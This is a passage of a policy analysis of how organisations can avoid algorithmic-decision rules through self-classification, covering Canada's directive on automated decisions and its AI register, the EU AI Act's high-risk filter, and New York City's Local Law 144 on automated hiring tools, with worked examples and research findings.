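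Other applicants succeeded by challenging the reasons they received. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes were mostly standard phrases that appeared to come from Chinook, and the court set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not properly considered the applicant's study plan. The judge did not find that Chinook had caused this, but warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

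*Mehrara* (2024) shows why a causal link is hard to prove. The court set aside a study permit refusal because the officer had not answered the applicants' detailed evidence, but it did not find that Chinook caused this failure. Applicants who must show how Chinook affected a decision need the material the tool generates, and the court cautioned that systematically deleting that material may not be best practice, particularly where there are risk indicators.

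As Karas and Asadi describe these cases, the court decided them by asking whether the officer's decision was reasonable and the process fair, not whether the directive covers Chinook. A finding that the officer made the decision therefore does not settle whether the directive applies. Karas and Asadi suggest that Chinook is better understood as a decision support tool than as a fully automated decision-maker, but supporting a decision is enough to bring a tool under the directive.

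### Published assessments and the AI register

Researchers can look for avoidance by comparing the number of published assessments with the number of systems in use. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada said that by late 2023 it had published seven assessments, more than any other department. In November 2025 the federal government released its first register of AI systems, with entries from 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register. The average institution therefore listed nearly ten systems, more than the number of assessments the immigration department had published two years earlier.

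The comparison exaggerates the gap. Departments have published further assessments since 2023, and one assessment can cover several related tools. The average is also misleading because a small number of institutions account for most of the registered systems. More importantly, the directive does not apply to most uses of AI. Das and colleagues found that 44% of the registered systems were still in development and only 39%, or about 160, were in production. Many of the systems translate text, search documents or help staff with drafting, so they make no decisions about people. Some belong to institutions the directive excludes, including the Canada Revenue Agency, and others may predate April 2020.

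However, it would be wrong to subtract every system that only government staff use, because those staff include officers who assess applicants. Das and colleagues put these systems at 86% of the register. One highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' requests to hire temporary foreign workers. Another draws on 28 banks of personal information to help border officials flag high-risk travellers and goods. Both appear to assist judgment, so the directive might well cover them if they meet the other conditions.

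About 21% of the registered systems, or 88, use personal information, which roughly indicates how many might need an assessment. If these are as likely as the others to be in production, about 34 are in use, or fewer than one per institution. This estimate is only illustrative, because some of the 34 will not affect decisions and about a quarter of the register's entries do not specify their data.

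The two lists also cover different systems, because the directive applies to simple rule-based software, which an AI register may leave out. The immigration department said the systems in three of its first seven assessments did not use AI. The register is also incomplete. It includes 42 institutions, so at least 55 of the roughly 97 institutions bound by the directive do not appear in it. Officials compiled it from existing sources, including published assessments, access to information requests and answers to Parliament, so a tool that a department never disclosed could be missing from both lists.

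Anyone trying to identify avoidance would have to check each system in production against the five conditions, which the register makes difficult. Its entries include a system's purpose, users, developer and data, but Das and colleagues found that they reveal little about how much discretion officials keep or how officials learn to interpret the output. If entries also stated whether the directive applies and, if not, which condition the system fails, outsiders could question a department's reasoning. The government consulted the public on improvements between January and March 2026 and planned to publish a report on the responses in the fall, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

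A department can truthfully report full compliance with the directive by counting only the systems it recognises as covered, so these reports don't resolve disputes about whether other systems should be covered too. In 2023 the immigration department told Parliament that nobody had found it or any of its employees in breach of the directive, and that it had received a perfect score for compliance in a government management review. The department had not yet finished its assessment of Chinook.

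## The EU AI Act and its high-risk list

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on a purpose trigger. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether people are creditworthy, so the lender from the earlier example cannot take its scoring software off the list by having a clerk click "confirm". Unlike Canada's directive, the Act binds companies as well as public bodies. How much the machine contributes to a decision matters only for an exemption, which covers listed systems that do only minor tasks. The company behind a system decides, at least at first, whether the exemption applies.

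The Act places most of the duties on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or markets it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties. A lender that builds and uses its own scoring software is both provider and deployer.

### Four questions for the provider

A provider has to answer four questions to classify a system. The table gives the answers for the lender's software and for a tool that files scanned documents for visa officers. The visa tool is an example from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026.

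| Question | The lender's scoring software | The visa filing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes, it learned from past loans | Yes, if it learned to recognise documents |
| Is its intended purpose listed in Annex III? | Yes, creditworthiness | Yes, visa applications |
| Does it meet a condition in Article 6(3)? | No, it scores applicants | Yes, its task is narrow and procedural |
| Does it profile people? | Yes | No |
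| Result | High-risk | Exempt |

The AI Act's definition of an AI system excludes software that infers nothing from its input. Canada's directive has no such limit, so it could cover the immigration tool Chinook even if the department is right that Chinook contains no AI. The AI Act would not cover a similar European tool without AI. FRA (2025), the EU's agency for fundamental rights, wants authorities to interpret the definition broadly, because simpler systems can also be biased and lead to discrimination.

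Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It names particular uses within each area, and the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives sorting CVs, scoring exams and credit scoring as examples. The list is exhaustive, so an unforeseen harmful use is not covered until the Commission adds it. The Commission must review the list every year.

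Article 6(1) separately classifies AI as high-risk if it is a product or a product's safety component and EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product.

The Article 6(3) filter exempts a listed system that meets any one of four conditions. The provider does not have to show separately that the system is harmless. The European Commission acknowledges that an exempted system may still pose some risks. It wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly, because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights, among other things. The filter does not apply to systems that profile people.

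### What high-risk status costs

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists the main requirements for high-risk systems: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, and human oversight. The provider must also carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. Most providers of Annex III systems do the assessment themselves. Outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026.

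Official technical standards would make compliance easier, because the law presumes that a provider who follows them complies. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research keeps up to date.

Estimates of the cost of compliance vary widely. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected compliance to add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the price of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Yew and colleagues cite figures of up to €400,000. High estimates usually include a quality management system, which a bank may already have but a start-up would need to build. The incentive to take legal risks to avoid these costs is little for a provider facing a €10,000 bill but strong for a start-up facing €400,000.

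Customers can also gain from an exemption. Some deployers will have to assess how certain high-risk systems affect people's fundamental rights before using them, and send the results to an authority. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. Customers don't have to do this work if the provider exempts its system, so "not high-risk" could become a selling point.

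### How the filter got into the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified every system with a listed use as high-risk, even if it only sorted incoming applications into folders. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the national governments, proposed to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and so unlikely to pose a significant risk.

The European Parliament's position of June 2023 limited the high-risk category to listed systems that posed a significant risk. But a provider that considered its system safe would have had to notify a national authority and give reasons, and the authority would have had three months to object.

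More than 100 civil society organisations warned in September 2023 that the filter would let providers exempt themselves, and asked legislators to return to the 2021 approach. The Parliament's own legal service criticised a draft of the conditions, saying it created legal uncertainty. The negotiators kept the filter and added the bar on profiling, but they replaced the Parliament's advance notification with a written self-assessment and an entry in an EU database. As a result, no official has to look at the provider's reasons before the system goes on sale.

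Businesses had a reasonable case for some kind of filter. Annex III covers whole stages of hiring, education and public administration, and many tools used there do nothing that could harm an applicant. A tool that finds duplicate attachments in visa files doesn't need the same documentation as one that predicts which travellers will overstay. Without a filter, small providers might spend heavily on paperwork that doesn't protect anyone, or stop selling to these sectors.

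The strength of this case depends partly on how many systems the list covers. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment expected 5–15% of AI systems to be high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 systems used in companies. It considered 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share of that sample could therefore be from 18% to 58%. The sample was not representative, and the study predates the final filter. Still, the large number of unclear cases supports both the argument that companies need clearer limits and the argument that, without them, providers have plenty of room to classify in their own favour.

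### The four conditions

The European Commission illustrates each condition with systems that could qualify and features that would rule a system out.

| Condition | Could be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by grade applied for, or flagging incomplete forms | Scoring or ranking files, or marking documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision, or linking its conclusions to the evidence | Proposing a substantially different solution |
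| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| A preparatory task | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a result in a particular case |

These examples would defeat the simplest kinds of reclassification. The lender's scoring model would still rank applicants if the lender renamed it a file-sorting aid. A system that showed a red band instead of the word "refuse" would still evaluate the particular case, and the Commission says a system that evaluates particular cases cannot be merely preparatory. An exempt preparatory tool can give the official only general information.

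Summaries are harder to classify. Suppose an asylum officer uses a language model that shortens a 60-page file to one page and recommends nothing. The provider could call this preparation, since the Act's preamble gives indexing, searching and processing as examples. But the model filters the file, and the officer may never read what it leaves out. The Commission exempts the visa filing tool only if it doesn't hide documents, and the same reasoning would count against the summary. *EU Rights Agency Warns Gaps in High-Risk AI Assessments*, BABL AI's account of the FRA's research, reports the agency's concern that even "preparatory" tools can materially influence decisions about asylum and benefits.

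According to the draft, an improvement made under the condition about improving finished work should not change the legal or economic position of the people affected. Yet the Commission also accepts tools that flag errors and contradictions. If such a tool shows an official that a refusal rested on a mistake, and the official then grants the benefit, the applicant's position has changed a great deal. The two statements are consistent only if one attributes the change entirely to the official.

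A tool that detects patterns in past decisions can have a larger role, because its findings may lead someone to reverse an earlier assessment. A person must first carry out a "proper" review, which the Commission describes as meaningful and comprehensive, and must consider the evidence behind the original assessment as well as the tool's warning. But the provider classifies the system before selling it and cannot know whether a customer's staff will review the flagged cases carefully or reverse them all.

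None of these examples is final. The Commission published the draft after missing a February 2026 deadline, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The consultation closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, says the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, but no final version appears to have come out by early December. The law firm Osborne Clarke warned in June that the filter could be narrower than many providers expected (*European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026), so providers may have pressed for changes. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

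### What counts as profiling

The exclusion of profiling systems may limit the filter more than the four conditions do. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which has three parts: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and its aim is to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, reliability or performance at work. An AI system always meets the first part. The systems that most worry applicants, such as those that score credit or rank job candidates, usually meet all three.

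A system can be high-risk because it profiles someone other than the applicant. One of the European Commission's examples is software that looks for inconsistencies in an employer's recruitment decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. It could meet the condition about patterns in past decisions, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

This example is hard to reconcile with one in the Act's preamble, which suggests that software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading could qualify for the filter. Grading is part of a teacher's performance at work, so a tool that singles out one teacher as too strict seems to evaluate that teacher. A provider could reply that the software compares sets of marks and draws no conclusion about the teacher. The answer then depends on how the provider words the software's report.

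According to the Commission, sorting people by age, sex or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgment. The Commission also excludes software that assesses the risk of a shipment from its route, container number and method of payment, because it evaluates goods rather than a person.

A provider of hiring software could try to use this distinction. Suppose its AI only reads CVs and copies each candidate's years of experience into a spreadsheet. A rule in the employer's spreadsheet, which isn't AI, then rejects everyone with less than five years. The provider can say that its AI evaluated nobody and only turned unstructured text into structured data, which the preamble gives as an example of a narrow procedural task.

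An authority could answer that the software was built to feed into the selection of candidates. Under the draft, procedural functions do not qualify for the exemption if they feed outputs that materially influence individual cases, at least where the functions are linked to a high-risk system. The provider would reply that a spreadsheet is not a high-risk system. This arrangement is less worrying than an opaque ranking, because a candidate can understand and challenge a five-year rule. But if the AI misreads a date, the candidate is still rejected, and nobody was required to test the software for such errors.

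### Human reviewers and split systems

In the European Commission's view, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is on the high-risk list in Annex III, because it cannot change the system's purpose. Human involvement can help a provider show that the system's task is narrow or preparatory, but a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". By contrast, Uber's case under Article 22 of the GDPR depended on what its employees in Kraków had done.

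The AI Act makes human oversight a duty that comes with high-risk status, so a lender cannot escape the Act by having a clerk confirm every refusal. Doing so may be a sign that the lender is not overseeing its software properly. The lender still has a reason to employ the clerk, because Article 22 of the GDPR also applies, and a human decision could free the lender from the GDPR's safeguards.

The Commission also addresses splitting by treating several AI systems as one if they together materially influence a decision about a person. An employer's hiring software might have one module that extracts skills from CVs, another that compares them with the job advertisement, and a third that sorts the results. The first module might be exempt under the filter on its own, but not as part of the combined system. The same rule covers AI agents, which are programs that carry out linked actions with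 some independence. The rule would deal with the chain of five modest filters discussed after the SCHUFA judgment more directly than the judgment does, because nobody would have to measure how strongly the employer relies on each filter.

The outcome is less clear if the employer buys the three modules from different firms. Each firm can truthfully describe a limited purpose for its module, and none sees the finished process. The employer may then become the provider of the combined system, because the Act gives a provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that only wanted to save time reviewing CVs is unlikely to realise this. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how duties pass along the supply chain.

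Where Annex III lists a use by a public authority, it also includes private firms acting on the authority's behalf, so a police force cannot avoid the list by hiring a contractor to run its software. These entries do not cover a firm that acts for itself, even if the law requires it to act. The Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The software is not high-risk as a law enforcement tool, although its warnings may well end up with the police.

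### Writing the intended purpose

Under the AI Act, a purpose trigger depends on the provider's account of the purpose. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation, all of which the provider writes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows the definition in full.

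The European Commission tries to stop providers from relying on a disclaimer to avoid high-risk classification. Suppose a company sells a general text-analysis tool. Its terms of service prohibit use in recruitment, but its website shows a manager using the tool to rank candidates. Under the draft guidelines, the tool is high-risk because the provider's overall presentation of it promotes a use that the terms prohibit. A provider that markets a tool for almost any purpose must also exclude high-risk uses clearly and consistently. Otherwise, the Commission will assume that the intended purpose includes them, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable.

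A court might not go that far. The Act distinguishes intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition is use outside the intended purpose. A provider could argue that the Commission wrongly treats a foreseeable use as an intended one. The Commission would reply that a company that advertises a tool for every use intends every use. That reply is convincing for a tool advertised without limits, but less convincing if the provider excluded recruitment in its contract and forgot to repeat the exclusion in a brochure.

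A company can still keep its tool off the high-risk list by careful drafting. If it removes the recruitment example from its website and excludes that use in all its documents, the tool no longer counts as intended for recruitment, even if the company suspects that some customers use it to rank candidates. A customer that does so takes on the provider's duties. Unlike the software company, that employer may have no lawyers or engineers to carry them out, and the authorities have few ways of finding it.

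The wording of Annex III also leaves other ways to avoid the high-risk list. Its entry on credit covers only natural persons and excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so a lender could describe part of its scoring as a fraud check. The European Commission also excludes the scoring of a small-business owner if the system uses only business data, and a check on a company owner who backs the company's loan. It excludes the second because it considers the company the main beneficiary. But the owner may lose their savings if the company fails. Lenders also now have a reason to steer self-employed customers towards products for companies.

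A provider that uses the filter must write an assessment and register its system in the EU database. Neither duty applies if the provider instead describes the system in a way that keeps it outside Annex III, so a provider that can make either argument will usually prefer to say that its system isn't listed.

### Reclassification and fines

Under Article 80, a national market surveillance authority can evaluate a system that a provider has exempted, order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and demand corrective action. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those requirements. The European Commission presents these powers as safeguards against misuse of the filter.

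The power to fine depends on the provider's motive. A provider that has documented its reasoning and obtained a legal opinion can say that it made an honest mistake. McBarnet attributes this protection to creative compliance. The authority can still order the provider to comply from then on, and the provider risks a fine if it refuses, but a provider that expects only an order may wait for one before complying.

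The maximum fine for breaking a provider's high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms. Some invented figures show the effect, assuming that an authority imposes the maximum fine on every provider it catches.

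| Provider (all figures invented) | Maximum fine | Cost of complying | Yearly chance of a fine that makes complying cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company, turnover €20 million | €600,000 | €300,000 a year | above 50% |
| Small company, turnover €20 million | €600,000 | €12,000 a year | above 2% |
| Large company, turnover €2 billion | €60 million | €300,000 a year | above 0.5% |

A small company with high compliance costs would therefore have little to fear from the fine alone. It might worry more about an order to correct the product, which could interrupt sales and drive customers away. The lower maximum is defensible because a €15 million fine would bankrupt many small firms, including those that misread a difficult provision. But small firms also produce a good deal of specialised hiring and education software, and a vendor's small size does not make a rejection less harmful to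 the applicant.

### The dispute over registration

Authorities can only check exemptions they know about, so the Act requires providers to register exempted systems in an EU database before selling them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this requirement as part of its Digital Omnibus on AI, while keeping the duty to document the assessment. The Commission argued that registration was a disproportionate burden for systems that were not high-risk.

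This argument depends on the provider's classification being correct, which the register would help others check. The EU's data protection authorities made a similar objection in a January 2026 joint opinion. They recommended keeping registration because removing it would reduce accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption without good reason.

The European Parliament and Council kept the registration requirement in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they removed two items from the form, a short summary of why the system is not high-risk and the list of EU countries where it is available. The provider still has to name the system, describe its intended purpose and identify the condition it relies on to claim that the system is not high-risk.

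A journalist will therefore be able to see that a company relies on the "preparatory task" exemption for a recruitment tool, but not why. If the entry describes software that "identifies the most suitable candidates", the claim looks doubtful, and the journalist or a trade union can still ask an authority to investigate. A carefully worded entry will reveal much less. Canada's AI register has a similar weakness, since its entries do not explain why a department thinks the directive does not apply.

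The deletion probably saves providers very little. They must still write an assessment explaining which condition applies and why the system does not profile people, and give it to an authority on request. Copying two sentences of it into a form would take a few minutes. A short summary need not reveal how a product works, which some providers may have wanted to keep from competitors. The European Commission encourages deployers to consult the database before buying a system, but they too will have to ask the provider for its reasons.

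Before this change, the FRA warned that the Act could create loopholes without further guidance on classification. It also wants the Commission and national authorities to monitor the use of the filter closely, and the Commission to revise the rules if providers misuse them. The Commission can add or change the filter's conditions through delegated legislation, without a new Act. But it will need evidence of how providers justify their exemptions, and the reduced form makes that evidence slower to collect because authorities have to request each assessment.

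### New dates and early market entry

The high-risk rules were due to apply to systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027, and also moved the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported that the amending regulation applied from 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

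As a result, nobody yet knows how often providers will use the filter or how strictly authorities will supervise it. The postponement also gives providers another 16 months to use an exclusion for existing systems. The Act will apply to a system already on the market on 2 December 2027 only if the provider later significantly changes its design.

The amended rules make this exclusion broad. A provider that has lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements. For example, a company could sell its hiring software to one employer in November 2027 and to 500 others over the following years. Those employers' applicants would have less protection than people assessed by an identical product that reached the market a month later.

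Some exclusion of this kind makes sense for copies of a system that are already in use. Customers rely on them, and the provider may be unable to reconstruct records of how it trained an old model. Without the exclusion, employers might have to stop using harmless software on the day the rules took effect. These reasons hardly apply to copies a company sells years later.

A provider keeps the exclusion only by leaving the design largely unchanged. This may be a serious disadvantage in a market where AI models improve every few months, and large customers may insist on a product that meets the new rules. A provider can reduce the disadvantage by changing the system in small steps and calling each one maintenance, as Canadian departments could do with their older systems. The regulation's preamble refers at one point to a design that "remains unchanged", which would rule out even small changes,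 but providers will naturally rely on the article itself, which requires a "significant" change before the duties apply.

Public authorities get only a temporary exclusion. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for their use must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. Private employers and lenders have no such deadline, so a bank could keep using a scoring model from 2027 as long as it predicts defaults well enough.

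## New York City's law on automated hiring tools

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring, since July 2023, whereas the EU's high-risk rules do not yet apply. Researchers and state auditors have tried to measure how employers respond to the law. Most employers in the main study had published nothing, but the researchers could not tell how many of them were breaking the law.

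### What employers must do

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the rule that implements it. Under the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may use a covered tool to screen job candidates, or employees for promotion, only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool, and explain how they can request another selection process, though it does not have to offer one.

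The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". In one of the department's examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. By a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

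Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break others. The city relied on publicity instead, expecting candidates to avoid employers with biased tools and employers to then demand better ones.

### "Substantially assist or replace"

The law covers software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Canada's federal directive has a similar test, but without the word "substantially". The department's rule then limited "substantially assist or replace" to three situations.

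| Situation in the rule | Invented example | How an employer could escape |
|---|---|---|
| The employer relies solely on the output | Software rejects everyone who scores below 60 | Consider something else as well |
| The output has more weight than any other criterion | The score counts for 40%, the interview 35% and references 25% | Give another criterion at least equal weight |
| The output overrules a conclusion based on other factors | A manager chooses a candidate, but a low score blocks the hire | Treat the score as advice |

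The rule covers the simplest kind of nominal human review, in which a recruiter confirms every rejection without opening a file. The recruiter considers no other factors, so the employer still relies solely on the tool's output. The department also states that an employer needs an audit even if it uses the tool only for early screening, so carefully reviewing the remaining candidates does not exempt the employer.

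The test of weight is easier to avoid because the rule does not define what counts as one criterion. The employer in the table could combine the interview and references into a single criterion called "human assessment", worth 60%. The software's 40% would no longer be the largest weight, but every candidate's total would stay the same.

A criterion can also have more or less influence than its official weight suggests. Suppose the software's score counts for 40% of a candidate's total and the interview for 60%. If the software's scores range from 20 to 100 while interviewers give everyone between 70 and 80, the software's score can change the total by up to 32 points and the interview by only 6.

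| Candidate (all figures invented) | Software score | Interview mark | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 78 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 68 |

Candidate A wins, even though the interviewer gave A the lowest mark and B the highest. The software largely determines the result because its scores vary more than the interviewer's, yet the employer can truthfully say that the interview has more weight.

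Whether the law covers a tool depends on how each employer uses it. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that two employers could use identical software and have different duties. A candidate who applied to both might be protected by an audit at only one.

### How the rule changed between drafts

The department's first draft, from September 2022, also covered tools whose output was used to "overrule or modify" conclusions based on other factors. In October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), asked the department to delete this provision, or at least to strike "or modify". The department removed "or modify" in its second draft, in the *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022). It said it had changed the definition "to ensure it is focused", but did not say whose request it had followed.

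The deletion made a large difference, because almost any score that affects a decision modifies someone's conclusion. Suppose a recruiter ranks a candidate third, sees a high software score and moves the candidate up to first. The score has modified the recruiter's conclusion but arguably not overruled it. The employer would have needed an audit under the first draft, but under the final rule it needs one only if the score outweighs every other criterion.

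The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on NYCs Revised AEDT Rules* (2023) warned that the change created "a loophole that could swallow the law". The group, which campaigns for civil rights in technology, expected employers to present a tool's output as a recommendation that staff would either rubber-stamp or hesitate to contradict. The final rule covers rubber-stamping, at least as written, but does not clearly cover a recruiter who reads the whole file and is still reluctant to disagree with the software.

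The law firm Gibson Dunn, writing for an unnamed client, welcomed the deletion in its *Comments Regarding Proposed Rules for Implementing Local Law 144 of 2021* (2023). It also wanted the rule to cover an output only if that output had "substantially more" weight than any other criterion, and to exempt tools that sort, filter or label candidates for human review. It argued that such tools only organise applications, as a spreadsheet does, and that people still decide.

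Large employers need help sorting applications. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, told the department it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in one financial year, according to the comments on the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. But sorting can determine which applications a recruiter reads, and the statute already excludes spreadsheets by name. The department adopted neither of Gibson Dunn's requests, and the final rule covers outputs such as rankings and recommendations.

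The final rule was also broader in one respect than the second draft, which covered only models refined through cross-validation or with training and testing data, which are standard steps in machine learning. The department dropped that condition, so an employer cannot avoid the law by using a model built without those steps.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 46 comments from the last round of consultation. Civil society groups frequently asked the department to remove the "substantially assist" criterion because it would let employers declare themselves exempt, while industry wanted to keep it. The department could not delete words from a statute, but it could have interpreted them more broadly. People who knew how the city had drafted the law told the researchers that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

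The law firm Proskauer soon advised employers that the law probably did not cover a tool unless its output was the only or most significant factor in a decision. This summary was narrower than the text it described, because that text was the first draft, which still contained "or modify".

### A search of 391 employers' websites

Wright and colleagues checked how many employers had published the required documents. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers and their profiles on the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might, but did not apply for any jobs. The researchers checked what the students found and then emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

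| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that met the researchers' understanding of the law.

These percentages do not represent all employers in the city. The researchers drew their sample mainly from firms that had hired Cornell graduates, which tend to offer professional jobs. They also included employers they already knew had published audits, which probably raised the rate. But the students could not see notices that employers sent by email, and they may have missed documents in obscure parts of a website. They also searched less than five months after enforcement began. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later found 44 published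 audit reports as of early November 2024, which is still few for a city with thousands of employers.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some may have used no automated hiring software, while others may have relied on the rule's narrow definition. Another employer used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. That change benefits applicants only if the human recruiters who replaced the software are fairer.

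Some employers misunderstood the definition, or described it in a way that suited them. Several told applicants on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the law. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

### What a missing audit can mean

An employer that decides the law does not apply to it does not have to record or report that decision. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations for a missing audit. The right-hand column shows how the law applies to each explanation.

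| Why an outsider finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
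| It sent the notice by email or post | Not as regards the notice |
| It published the documents where nobody can find them | Probably, because publication must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Self-classification causes the greatest difficulty. An outsider might learn from a vendor's advertising that an employer uses a scoring tool, which would rule out the first explanation. But the outsider would still need to know how much weight the hiring managers give the score, and only the employer knows that.

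For the same reason, nobody can calculate a compliance rate from the number of published audits. Suppose all 14 employers that had New York openings and published audits were covered. The compliance rate would be 70% if 20 of the 267 employers used covered tools, but 7% if 200 did.

A low count therefore does not prove widespread avoidance, but it does show that the law largely failed to inform the public, since applicants would have learned nothing about the employer's software from most of these websites. French trade unions could at least check a declared headcount against other evidence. In New York, an employer can decide that the law does not apply to it and make no public statement.

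### Why employers might hide a bad result

An employer that publishes a ratio below 0.8 gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence for a discrimination claim. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise a client to withhold an unfavorable audit, even though this breaks Local Law 144, because a discrimination case could cost more than the city's penalties.

The city can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At the top rate, a single violation that lasted all year would cost $547,500. If an employer that withholds its audit has a 1% chance of receiving that penalty each year, its average cost is $5,475 a year. iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in the first federal settlement over bias in automated hiring, which concerned age discrimination. If publishing a bad ratio raises the chance of such a settlement by more than 1.5 percentage points, withholding the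 audit is cheaper. The threshold would be lower if a claim also involved large legal fees or many applicants.

An employer with good impact ratios has much less to fear from publishing them, and may improve its reputation. The public will then see mostly favourable audits, even if many tools perform badly. Consistent with this, Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

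Wright and colleagues do not treat this as proof. The published tools may be fairer, perhaps because employers chose them with the audit in mind. The 386 ratios come from only 13 reports, so a few good tools could account for most of them. But the researchers know of one employer that removed its report from its website before the study began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

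Some published figures may also be unreliable. The rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratios of groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because small numbers can distort a ratio. Auditors left 20% of the ratios out of the reports for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the department gave so little guidance on sampling that a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that produced excellent results. Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split between men and women.

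An employer that expects a bad result can avoid all these risks by deciding, before it pays for an audit, that the law does not cover its tool. A claimant then has no damaging report to obtain in court. The employer also never finds out whether the tool discriminates, so it has less reason to replace it.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023, after sending 42 invitations. Many saw employers' discretion over whether the law covers them as a central weakness, and one said that the definition "creates huge loopholes". Auditors have an interest in saying this because they would earn more under a broader law, but they also hear how clients reason. One said the "first hurdle" was clients asking whether an audit was a good use of resources.

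### The Comptroller's audit of the city

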